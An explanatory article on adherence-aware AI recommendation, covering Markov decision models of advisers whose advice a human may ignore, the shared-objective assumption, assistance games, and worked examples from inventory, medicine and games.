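# The shared-objective assumption between a human and an AI adviser, and what happens when their goals diverge

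## What it means for an adviser and a decision maker to share an objective

Many AI systems recommend actions that they cannot carry out. A medical program may suggest a treatment, but a doctor decides what to prescribe; a traffic system may suggest a route, but a driver chooses the road. Researchers who model such arrangements distinguish the adviser, the AI system that makes the recommendation, from the decision maker, the person who receives it and then acts. Many of their models also make the shared-objective assumption, which is that the same long-term standard of success applies to both parties. Under this assumption, the two can disagree about which action to take but not about what counts as success.

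*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) simulates a shop owner who decides how many units of each product to reorder. Stock, orders and demand each range from 0 to 100 units, and demand varies at random. The owner habitually orders a set amount once stock falls to a certain threshold. Each period, an algorithm recommends a quantity, and she either uses it or follows her habit. The shop's result for the period is its income from sales minus the cost of the order and the cost of holding stock.

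### States, policies and the return

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of repeated choices like these. The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, here the stock on the shelf. The *action* is the quantity ordered. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that those chances don't depend on anything earlier. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here the period's profit. The *discount factor* λ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period of delay. With λ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next week counts as 90 today, and the same profit in two weeks counts as 81.

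A *policy* is a rule that picks an action (or a recommendation) in every state. The owner's threshold habit is her *baseline policy*, the one she uses when she isn't following advice. The algorithm's policy picks the quantity to recommend at each stock level.

To compare policies we need a single score for each, and that score is the *return*: the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, define it by a sum that, written out term by term, looks like this:

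$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \lambda r_1 + \lambda^2 r_2 + \lambda^3 r_3 + \cdots \right]$$

Here π is the policy, and $r_t$ is the reward in period t, which depends on the state at that time, the action taken and the state that follows. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the ways events could unfold if π chooses the actions. A policy that earned 10 every period would have a return of 10/(1 − λ), which is 100 when λ = 0.9. Because the return adds up rewards over the whole future, the best policy will sometimes accept a low reward now, for example by placing a large and costly order, to avoid empty shelves later.

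### The assumption, stated exactly

An adviser and a decision maker share an objective if both rank courses of action by the return defined by the same reward function r and the same discount factor λ. If they also agree about the transition probabilities and the present state, they will rank all policies in the same order. The order would stay the same even if their reward values differed because one counted in euros and the other in cents, or because one added a fixed bonus to every period.

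Sharing a person's objective in this sense means having her reward as one's own objective, which is different from wanting the same things for oneself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that infers from a person's morning behaviour that she wants coffee. She needs a robot whose fixed objective is her reward, so that it brings her the coffee rather than wanting coffee for itself.

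Published models can state the assumption very briefly. Faros and colleagues say in one sentence that the algorithm and the human decision maker "share the same objective". They then define a single return, introduce it as the human's objective, and look for the recommendations that maximise it. The human follows each recommendation with probability θ, the *adherence level*, and otherwise reverts to her baseline. The result is a mixture of the recommended and baseline policies, called the *effective policy*, and the algorithm maximises the return of this mixture. Because the model has no second reward function, it cannot represent a conflict of goals.

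Grand-Clément and Pauphilet make the same assumption implicitly. They treat the return as the decision maker's goal and define the recommendation problem as maximising that return. Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, are more explicit. They assume that the human and the AI platform receive the same observations, and that the platform perfectly observes the human's action and the resulting reward. They take the second assumption to imply that the two receive consistent rewards, which they say the platform needs to anticipate what the human will do. They add that applications in which people may interpret rewards differently, such as economic systems, will need further analysis.

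In these models, the shared objective is a claim about how the decision maker would judge the results, and only loosely a claim about how she behaves. She does not maximise the return. Her baseline policy is whatever she has been doing, which may be quite bad. In the framework of Dave and colleagues, her choice depends on an "internal state", a catch-all for her reading of the situation, her self-confidence and her openness to AI suggestions, none of which has to serve the reward. Her behaviour is therefore weak evidence for or against a shared objective. An owner who overrides the software because she distrusts it and one who overrides it because she wants something other than profit can both appear in the model as the same θ below 1.

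### Four things that two parties can share or not share

Two parties can differ in at least four ways, and people often run them together:

- the reward function, i.e. how good each outcome is;
- the discount factor, i.e. how much later outcomes count;
- beliefs about how the world works, i.e. the transition probabilities;
- information about the present state.

The objective consists only of the reward function and the discount factor. Decision theory has long separated objectives from beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the statistician Leonard Savage's version, in which the value of an act x is $\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(x(s))$, where p(s) is the person's probability for each state of the world and u(x(s)) is her "taste" for the outcome that the act produces in that state. This clean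 separation requires that her taste for an outcome not change with the state. Benavoli and colleagues do not impose that condition in their own work, because they want to learn preferences directly from choices.

An adviser and a manager can both want to maximise the shop's profit and still disagree about what to order. Suppose the shop sells strawberries, which cost 6 a box, sell for 10 and are worthless by evening. Customers buy 20 boxes on a quiet day and 60 on a busy one. An order of 20 boxes earns 80 either way. An order of 60 earns 240 on a busy day and loses 160 on a quiet one, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a busy day is above 60%. The adviser's model, fitted to past sales, puts that chance at 50%, which makes the large order worth 40 on average, so the adviser recommends 20 boxes. The manager has seen a poster for a street festival and puts the chance at 90%, which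 makes the large order worth 200 on average, so she orders 60.

The manager and the system differ because she has information about the present state that the system lacks. Entering the festival into the system removes that difference, provided that the system's model matches her view of how festivals affect strawberry sales. If it doesn't, their beliefs will still differ even though they share the same information. Records of earlier festivals could narrow that gap too.

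Suppose the manager has to spend an evening unloading any large delivery, which she counts as a loss of 170, while the adviser's reward function counts only profit. Even on a day that is certain to be busy, 60 boxes are worth 240 − 170 = 70 to her, less than the 80 she gets from 20 boxes, so she will order 20 whatever anyone tells her about demand. When both put the chance of a busy day at 50%, the adviser also recommends 20 boxes, although their objectives differ. Neither agreement nor disagreement about an action establishes whether they share an objective.

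Two parties can also agree on every future cash flow and still reach opposite decisions because their discount factors differ. Suppose a refrigerated display costs 100 now and brings in an extra 10 every week, starting next week. With a discount factor of λ = 0.95, those gains are worth 190 today and the display is worth buying, but with λ = 0.9 they are worth only 90 and it isn't.

In real workplaces, different sources of disagreement occur together. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise a field study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order and workers sometimes pick another. The algorithm does not account for whether items fold or compress, so workers can fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommends. These overrides reflect a difference in information. Workers also switch to larger boxes, and the field researchers hypothesise that they do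 so to save themselves packing effort, at the expense of time and cost. If they are right, these overrides reflect a difference in objective. Only the first kind of override is a reason to give the software better data about the items.

Economists use the term "team" for a group that shares some of the four but not all. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers with "common interests and beliefs" who control different decisions and may act on different information. He places the theory of teams midway between the theory of individual choice and the theory of games. Researchers still build on this theory. *TeamGym* (2026), a test environment for groups of AI agents, gives all agents one payoff, spreads the relevant information among them and limits the messages they can exchange. An adviser and a decision maker who share an objective are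 close to being a two-person team, but the shared-objective assumption alone doesn't guarantee common beliefs.

### Why different fields make the assumption

In operations research, the study of how organisations should schedule, stock and allocate, the assumption is mostly a modelling convenience. It isolates the question of how to advise someone who doesn't always listen, and it keeps the mathematics tractable. With a single return there is a definite best recommendation policy, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to compute it by converting the problem into an ordinary MDP. With two returns the problem becomes a game, because a sensible decision maker will ask why the adviser recommends what it does. The premise is also fairly believable in some intended applications. In their medical example, the practitioner chooses treatments to maximise a patient's chances of survival, and it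 is hard to object to software with the same aim. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet don't claim that the premise holds everywhere. They list conflicting objectives among the documented causes of overrides, and they leave models in which human and algorithm have different objectives to future work.

AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want, treats a shared objective as a property that engineers should try to give a system. The standard formal version is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. At the start, chance selects a state of the world and a parameter that fixes the reward function. Both players know the probabilities with which chance selected the parameter, but only the human observes it, so the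 robot starts out without knowing the reward it shares with the human. In every round, both observe the current state, act, and receive the reward, and the world moves to a new state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the common payoff by itself gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Their robot acts on the world directly, whereas an adviser can only make recommendations.

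Later work has kept this core. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a human and an assistant interact repeatedly and share a reward function. Only the human observes a hidden state of the world, and the assistant can learn about it only from her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also starts from a shared reward function, with a parameter that only the human observes. Assistance games are peculiar within the four-way list because the players share an objective, yet the missing information is about that objective.

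Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain most clearly why they aim at a shared objective when they compare their problem with the one economists study between employers and employees. Employers have trouble with employees because employees have desires of their own. An artificial agent, they argue, has no such prior desires, so misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between the person and the machine. In their view, if designers could write down the right reward function, they could program it in. This strong claim assumes that designers can install any objective they choose and that the only difficulty is finding out which one to install.

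Economists who study advice usually assume that the adviser and the decision maker have different interests, and they treat a shared objective as the limiting case in which the problem becomes easy. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Under the model's assumptions, communication is in a specific sense more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare presents the sender as an adviser and the receiver as a decision maker, such as an expert counselling a president on tax policy, and notes that they can communicate freely if their interests coincide completely. Economists start from conflict because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, human advisers have careers,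 fees and opinions of their own.

Some economists now make the same assumption when the adviser is a machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), the designer of an algorithm wants the best expected outcome but has to reach it through a decision maker who may hold private information and "may not share the designer's objective". Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model the AI itself as a consultant with preferences. By this they mean that training and fine-tuning lead the system to act as though it were maximising an objective, which need not match the user's preferences and which she does not directly control. This counts against the claim that misalignment in AI is purely a matter of missing information, since a user could describe her goal perfectly and still face a system that its developer had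 optimised for another one. Their model also rules out a fully shared objective by design. Because a deployed AI consultant typically sees only its conversation with the user, they let its payoff depend on the transcript and the state of the world, but never directly on what the user gains. The closest such an adviser can come to sharing her objective is to maximise the benefit that some model of her behaviour predicts.

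## Advice that may be ignored when both sides want the same thing

An adviser that shares the decision maker's objective still has to plan for the times when she ignores its advice. A plan that works well if she completes it can go badly if she drops it halfway. Recommending the best action is therefore sometimes a mistake, even though both parties judge the result by the same standard.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a task of at most two steps. The user first goes left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Going right gives no reward but leads to a second choice, where right gives 1 and left gives −1. An inexperienced user would pick at random at the second choice. Without help, she goes left at the start and gets 0.5. The best plan is to go right twice, which gives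 1.

Suppose the adviser always recommends that plan, and the user follows each recommendation with probability θ, whether or not she followed the one before. She goes right at the start only when she follows the advice, because her own habit is to go left. At the second choice she follows the advice with probability θ and earns 1. Otherwise she picks at random and earns 0 on average, so arriving at the second choice is worth θ to her. Her return is

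$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} + \theta^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{2} + \theta\left(\theta - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The last term is negative whenever θ lies between 0 and 1/2, so the advice then leaves her worse off than no advice. At θ = 0.4 she earns 0.46, and at θ = 0.8 she earns 0.74. The worst case is θ = 0.25, where she earns about 0.44. The plan works only if she listens twice. If she listens only once, the adviser has led her to give up a safe 0.5 for a choice she handles badly.

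A better adviser works backwards from the second choice, where it should always recommend right, since that can only help. At the first choice, recommending left gives the user 0.5 for certain, because the advice matches her habit. If the adviser recommends right and she listens, she gets a position worth θ instead. So it should recommend right at the first choice only if θ > 1/2. An observer who saw it recommend left to a user with θ = 0.4 might wrongly conclude that it didn't know the best plan, or that it wanted something other than her success.

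### The adherence-aware MDP

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet generalize this reasoning into a method they call the adherence-aware MDP. They assume that the transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor, and the decision maker's baseline policy and adherence level are known.

The starting point is the effective policy:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

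Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommendation policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline. The formula mixes probabilities. If a shop owner would order 40 units on her own and the software recommends 60, then with θ = 0.7 she orders 60 with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3, but never the average of 54.

The next step is to find the value v(s) of each state s, meaning the return that she can expect from that state onwards under the best possible advice. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. This relation is the Bellman equation. With partial adherence it becomes

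$$v(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{\theta\, q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\, q(s,a')\Big\}$$

$$\text{where}\quad q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \lambda\, v(s')\,\big]$$

The quantity q(s, a) is what she gets by actually taking action a now, with advice continuing afterwards. The first term in the braces covers the case in which she follows the recommendation a, and the second covers the case in which she reverts to her habit. (Faros and colleagues print a version without the λ. This looks like a slip, since their return and their learning rule both include it.)

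The second term does not depend on a. So as long as θ is above zero and the same for every recommendation, the adviser recommends the action with the highest q(s, a), just as it would if it were choosing the action itself. Adherence affects the recommendation only through v(s′), the value of the states that come next. In the left/right example, the adviser at the first choice compares 0.5 with the value of reaching the second choice. That value is θ, whereas a planner who expected full obedience would put it at 1.

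The last step is a change of viewpoint that makes the problem easy to solve. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat the recommendation itself as the action and fold the decision maker into the environment. The new transition probabilities and rewards are

$$P'(s'\mid s,a) = \theta\, P(s'\mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a')$$

$$r'(s,a) = \theta\, \bar r(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,\bar r(s,a')$$

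where $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for action a in state s. In the left/right example, the "action" of recommending right at the start leads to the second choice with probability θ and to the safe 0.5 with probability 1 − θ. Recommending right at the second choice carries an average reward of θ. The result is an ordinary MDP, known as the *surrogate MDP*, and its best policy is the best advice.

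Standard software can solve the advice problem. One method, value iteration, starts by guessing that every state is worth 0, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most λ. Like any ordinary MDP, the advice problem has a best policy in which the adviser never randomises and always gives the same advice in the same state, regardless of what happened earlier.

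### What follows for the adviser

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for every adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and for any size of loss, there is an MDP in which the ordinary optimal advice, which assumes full adherence, leaves the decision maker worse off than her baseline by at least that much. Their proof uses five states, one of which, they suggest, could stand for a treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. Her usual treatment leads to a good condition with a reward of 1 in every later period. The new treatment gives a single reward of 0.1 and leads to the same good condition if she continues it correctly. If she falls back on her own judgement after starting it, she makes a mistake that gives a reward of −1 in every period from then on. This flaw in her baseline has never done any harm because she never starts the new treatment by herself.

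With λ = 0.99, her usual treatment has a return of about 98. The bonus adds 0.1 and the mistake subtracts 196. If she follows 90% of recommendations, advising the new treatment lowers her return to about 80. The advice raises her return only if she follows it more than 99.9% of the time. As λ approaches 1, the mistake affects more of the future and the loss grows without limit.

An adviser that accounts for θ avoids this. The return from optimal advice never falls as θ rises. Suppose one person follows 40% of recommendations and another follows 80%. The adviser can make the second person behave like the first by recommending the intended action half the time and her baseline action the other half, so it can do at least as well with her as with the first. At θ = 0 the return equals the baseline's, so optimal advice never does worse than no advice. Fixed advice has no such guarantee. In the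 left/right example, the return from always recommending right falls as θ rises from 0 to 0.25 and only then starts to improve.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take the result to suggest that raising adherence is always beneficial. That is right within their model, where the adviser re-optimises its advice and the return belongs to the decision maker. If the return belonged to someone else, greater adherence would still raise it but might leave the decision maker worse off.

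The best recommendation policy is also piecewise constant in θ, staying the same over an interval and then jumping to another policy. The left/right example has a single jump, at θ = 1/2. Near θ = 1, the best advice is always the ordinary optimal policy, so a designer can ignore small amounts of disobedience, though in some problems "small" means less than 0.1%. Near θ = 0, the best recommendation is the action that would yield the most reward if she went back to her habit in every later period. A rough estimate of θ is therefore good enough in the middle of an interval but may be badly misleading near a jump.

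In some problems, the adherence level θ doesn't affect the best advice. If the current action has no influence on later states, the adviser should recommend the action with the highest immediate reward. For example, when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, her overrides lower the return but don't change what the software should recommend for the next patient. The adviser can also ignore θ in any state from which the baseline already achieves the best possible return, because recommending the baseline action there is optimal whatever θ is.

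The best advice depends on when the overrides occur as well as how many there are. The model requires that her choice to follow the advice in one period be independent of her choices in other periods. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider a person who decides once, at the start, either to follow every recommendation or to follow none. Her expected return is θ times the return of the recommended policy plus 1 − θ times that of the baseline, so for any θ the best advice is the ordinary optimal policy. In the left/right example with θ = 0.4, this person earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 from the same advice that gives the inconsistent user 0.46. Both follow 40% of recommendations on average, so that percentage alone is not enough to determine which advice to give.

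### How large the losses are in less artificial problems

Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical cases, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also computed the losses in two problems from the operations literature, with λ = 0.99 in both. In one, a machine passes through eight conditions, the last being breakdown, and in each period the decision maker repairs it or waits. The reward per period is 20 for a working machine, zero for a broken one, and 18 or 10 for one under repair, depending on the repair. The ordinary optimal policy waits in the first four conditions and repairs from the fifth onwards. In the other problem, a patient's condition has five levels of severity, and death is a sixth state with a reward of zero. Low, medium and high doses of a drug give rewards of 20, 15 and 10 per period, since a stronger treatment is more invasive. The ordinary optimal policy gives a low dose in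 the two mildest conditions and a high dose in the other three.

The table shows how ordinary advice, designed for θ = 1, performs against the best advice for the true θ.

| Problem | Baseline policy | Range where ordinary advice works | Largest loss below that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | No loss for θ ≥ 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Machine | Repair only after a breakdown | Loss of about 0.5% at most for θ ≥ 0.35 | 4.01% |
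| Patient | Always low dose | No loss for θ ≥ 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always medium dose | No loss for θ ≥ 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always high dose | No loss for θ ≥ 0.20 | Close to 0 |

The losses are modest compared with the theoretical worst case, and they depend heavily on the person's baseline, meaning what she does when she ignores the advice. A doctor who always prescribes the high dose loses some reward on mild cases but does little damage in severe ones, so the adviser can mostly ignore her overrides. A doctor who always prescribes the low dose makes her mistakes in severe cases, where they are most dangerous. A designer who knew θ but not the baseline would therefore know very little about how large the losses could be. These results were computed for invented baselines, so they show how sensitive advice can be to adherence but not how much a real hospital or factory loses.

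### A decision maker who chooses when to listen

So far, chance has determined whether the decision maker follows the advice, with probability θ. A real person may instead decide case by case, for instance by following advice on small matters and overriding it on large ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cover this possibility with a pessimistic model. In each state and period, the decision maker chooses a probability of following the advice, between θ and 1, that makes the return as low as possible.

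The best advice for a person who adheres at random with probability θ is also the best advice against this adversary, and it secures the same return. The adviser can recommend the baseline action in any state, so when optimal advice recommends something else, following it must be at least as good as reverting to the baseline. The adversary therefore does the most damage by following the advice as rarely as the rules allow, which is exactly θ of the time in every state. The same holds if she has to be consistent over time, across states, or both, and whether she picks her probabilities before or after seeing the recommendation policy.

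The equivalence holds only for optimal advice. In the left/right example, suppose θ = 0.4 is the lower limit and the adviser always recommends right. An adversarial user follows the first recommendation with certainty and the second with probability 0.4, which reduces the return to 0.40. A user who adheres at random gets 0.46 from the same advice. The optimal adviser recommends left at the start, and neither user can then get less than 0.5.

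Grand-Clément and Pauphilet present the adversarial model as a conservative way to handle people who deviate because they have other information or conflicting objectives. In those cases it protects the return written into the algorithm, but not necessarily the person's own interests. The strawberry manager, for example, dislikes unloading large deliveries. On a day that is certain to be busy, 60 boxes earn a profit of 240 but are worth only 70 to her, while her usual 20 boxes are worth 80 by either measure. Profit-maximising software recommends 60. If she follows it half the time, average profit rises from 80 to 160, but the average value to her falls from 80 to 75. The guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline therefore applies only to profit.

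The guarantee also depends on her having only two options, following the recommendation or keeping her old habit. If the advice annoyed her into cancelling the delivery, neither the formula nor the theorem would apply.

The adversarial argument is useful in practice even when objectives agree, because an adviser rarely knows θ exactly. Suppose a designer knows only that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the advice with the best worst case is the optimal advice for the lowest value, 0.4. A reliable lower limit is therefore enough to guarantee that the advice does no worse than the baseline. They also extend the method to a baseline policy that the designer knows only roughly.

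This caution can reduce the user's payoff. In the left/right example, an adviser that plans for θ = 0.4 recommends left, and if the true value is 0.8, the user gets 0.5 when she could have had 0.74. The opposite error, planning for 0.8 when the true value is 0.4, loses her only 0.04. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, however, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. Neither error is always worse, but only overestimating θ can leave the user worse off than if she had never had an adviser, since the most she can lose from an underestimate is a possible improvement.

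### Learning θ from behaviour

A new adviser usually doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from what the person does. The obvious method is to count how often she takes the recommended action, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the recommendation matches what she would have done anyway, her action doesn't show whether she was following it.

Faros and colleagues build the counting method into Q-learning, a standard technique for learning to act without a model of the environment. It keeps a table with an entry Q(x, u) for every state x and action u, which estimates the return from taking that action and continuing from there. After each period the algorithm moves the relevant entry part of the way towards a new estimate. In the adherence-aware version the new estimate is

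$$r + \lambda\Big[\hat\theta\,\max_{u'} Q(x',u') + (1-\hat\theta)\,Q\big(x',g_{b}(x')\big)\Big]$$

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the new state, $g_b(x')$ is the baseline action in that state and $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of adherence. After n observations, the algorithm updates that estimate to $(n\hat\theta + 1)/(n+1)$ if she took the recommended action, and to $n\hat\theta/(n+1)$ if she didn't. Setting $\hat\theta = 1$ gives ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that she will always take the best action from the next state on.

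The method can start without the transition probabilities or θ, but it needs the baseline policy, which must be deterministic. Faros and colleagues require a deterministic policy so that the algorithm can distinguish a baseline action from a recommended one, but this doesn't help when the two are the same. They give no separate rule for those periods. If the algorithm counted them as adherence, its estimate would be too high, which is the error that can make a person do worse than her baseline.

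Faros and colleagues tested the method on the simulated shop and on the machine-replacement problem. They set λ to 0.9, and the simulated decision makers followed about 70% of recommendations. In both problems, the adherence-aware algorithm earned a higher average reward than either ordinary Q-learning or the baseline alone. When they varied θ, its advantage over the baseline was slight below 0.5 and clear above it. Learning took much longer for the shop than for the machine because the shop has many more states. The researchers also prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal values if its adjustments shrink over time at a suitable rate. Their simulations fixed the adjustment rate at 0.9, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the runs they report.

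Dieckow and Murena drop the requirement that the adviser know the baseline. Their assistant begins with a range of hypotheses about the user, each of which combines a rule for accepting suggestions with a pattern of behaviour when she doesn't. At every step it draws a sample of hypotheses according to their current probabilities, works out the best advice for each, and draws its suggestion from the average of those policies. Then it watches what she does and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using

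$$P(\text{action observed}) = \theta\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{action} = \text{suggestion}\} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{action})$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the user took the suggested action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant considers θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2 equally likely, knows that the user picks at random at the second choice of the left/right task, and suggests right. She goes right with probability 0.9 if θ = 0.8 and 0.6 if θ = 0.2. If she goes right, the probability that θ = 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If she goes left, it falls to 0.2. The assistant therefore learns more from a single refusal than from a single acceptance. If her habit was to go right anyway, she would go right under both hypotheses, so the probabilities correctly stay at 0.5.

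In their tests, a simulated user tries to reach a target on a grid where some landmarks attract or repel her. With strongly repellent zones and acceptance probabilities of up to 0.3, their assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best route, and it matched an assistant that had the correct user model from the start. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as the simpler assistant. Dieckow and Murena call the environment a toy and leave tests with people to future work.

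Their set-up also shows how easily goals can diverge in such a model. The assistant's reward depends only on the target and a small penalty per step, and it treats the user's dislike of a landmark as a quirk to plan around. If a real person avoided a street because she felt unsafe there, the same assistant would learn to predict her detours accurately but still count them as mistakes.

### When to stay silent

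In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, an adviser never needs to stay silent, because recommending the baseline action has the same effect as saying nothing. But people get tired of constant prompts, so *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds an option to *defer*, in which the machine makes no recommendation and the person follows her own policy.

Their model of how she responds to advice also differs in a way that makes silence more valuable. The adherence level θ(s, a) can depend on both the state and the recommended action. If she rejects a recommendation, she chooses among the other actions, so θ is the total probability that she takes the recommended one. If she would take an action half the time without advice, and her adherence level for it is 0.3, recommending it makes her less likely to take it, so the machine does better to say nothing.

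To keep the adviser from talking too much, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty β from its reward for each piece of advice. They prove that whenever the resulting policy speaks, advising at that point and optimally afterwards is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone until the end. In the left/right example, with the original response rule and θ = 0.8, the adviser makes one recommendation at the start and, with probability 0.8, a second one later, so it speaks 1.8 times on average. The net return is 0.74 − 1.8β, against 0.5 for silence, so advising is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.13. A user who would rather not choose β can instead limit the average number of pieces of advice per episode, for example to three.

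Whether the adviser and the user share an objective depends partly on what β measures. If it measures how much each interruption bothers the user, including it brings the adviser's reward closer to hers, and leaving it out would create a small misalignment. Chen and colleagues suggest that users could set β themselves. If a company set it to suit its own purposes, it would change the adviser's objective without changing the user's.

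Chen and colleagues study learning in two cases. In the easier one, the machine is given the environment and the person's baseline policy, and has to learn only her adherence levels. It starts by assuming that she follows all advice, gives the advice that would be best if she did, and lowers its estimates as she overrides it. The return from optimal advice never falls as adherence rises, so overestimating adherence also overestimates the return and leads the machine to test what it hasn't yet ruled out. It therefore eventually finds good advice, though the person may receive bad advice along the way. The number of practice episodes it needs grows with the square of the episode's length, while the comparable general-purpose method needs a number that grows with the cube. In the harder case, the machine is given none of this information. It first explores without aiming at any particular reward,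 then computes near-optimal advice for every value of β at once. The number of episodes it needs grows with the fifth power of the episode's length.

The main test was a version of the video game *Flappy Bird* on a grid of 7 by 20 cells, in which a bird collects stars and must not hit walls. Chen and colleagues wrote two simple policies to stand in for human players. The "greedy" player goes for stars in the next column, and the "safe" player avoids walls in the next column. Both follow the advice to climb fast with probability 0.7 and most other advice with probability 0.9. With β = 0.3, the machine gave the greedy player almost no advice in the opening stretch, which is full of stars, and advised it mainly where there were walls. The machine gave the safe player little advice among the walls and advised it in the parts with stars. This is desirable behaviour, although two hand-written rules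 with fixed adherence levels are far simpler than any human player.

### When adherence depends on the advice

The earlier result that an adviser can ignore adherence when decisions are unrelated assumes that θ is the same for every recommendation. It no longer holds if people accept some recommendations more readily than others. Suppose a doctor's usual dose is worth 2, an intermediate dose 8 and the best dose 10. She accepts the best dose 30% of the time, because it is so far from her practice, and the intermediate dose 90% of the time. Otherwise, she gives her usual dose. Recommending the best dose yields an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, while recommending the intermediate dose yields 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. The adviser should therefore recommend the intermediate dose, even though the choice doesn't affect future decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that, with a deterministic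 baseline, a surrogate MDP can still handle adherence levels that vary by state and action.

In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri build a framework in which the probability that a person accepts a recommendation may depend on the recommendation, on what she was about to do, and on the whole history of advice and actions. They keep this "compliance function" separate from the model of the environment, assuming that a recommendation affects the world only through what she does. A designer can then learn how people respond to advice and evaluate a new advice policy without learning the environment again. The designer can also estimate the baseline policy, which is what she does on her own, from her actions in periods when the system gave no advice. This requires records of such periods, but it avoids assuming that the baseline is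 already known, and it avoids the problem of actions that match the recommendation, which she might have taken anyway.

They also split the total loss from imperfect compliance into a loss for each period. This shows that overrides cause large losses in states where the available actions differ widely in value and the baseline chooses poorly. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri apply these ideas to data from an experiment in which people played a game about charging electric vehicles with recommendations from an algorithm. These data are closer to real behaviour than the simulations above. However, they are used to suggest improvements to the algorithm, which is weaker evidence than testing the improved algorithm with new players.

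*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) relaxes the response model further by letting the person's action follow any probability distribution that depends on the recommendation and the context. For example, a driver advised to accelerate at a certain rate might accelerate somewhat less, which a two-way choice between advice and habit cannot represent. However, the designer has to learn a whole distribution of responses for each recommendation instead of a single θ.

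The advice itself can also change adherence. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) concerns apps that recommend a daily treatment to a patient. Each patient has an "engagement state", a number that represents her current capacity to adhere. Burdensome recommendations can lower it, and following a recommendation can either lower it through fatigue or raise it by giving her confidence. The app has to learn over time how each patient reacts. A demanding exercise plan might be the best advice for today but a mistake over the month, because it uses up the patient's willingness to follow later advice. Dieckow and Murena found a similar effect in a simulation where acceptance decayed over time. The assistant could choose to suggest nothing, and it saved its suggestions for the critical states.

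Grand-Clément and Pauphilet are wary of going far in this direction because they expect that a model in which advice and adherence keep adjusting to each other would be intractable for complex problems with many stages. They also warn that any fixed account of why people deviate could be wrong, and that the error would carry over into the advice. They suggest estimating θ continually from recent behaviour, using methods designed for quantities that drift slowly or jump occasionally. This would detect that a person had begun to follow advice less, but would not identify the reason.

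## The same goal with different beliefs or information

People often override good advice because they expect it to turn out badly. A driver who greatly overestimates the danger of the fast lane will take over when her car moves into it, even though she and the car's software have the same goal, a quick trip without an accident. The models in the previous section would treat her override as a chance event with probability 1 − θ. Software with an accurate model of her beliefs can predict the override and plan to avoid it.

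### Steering someone who has the wrong model

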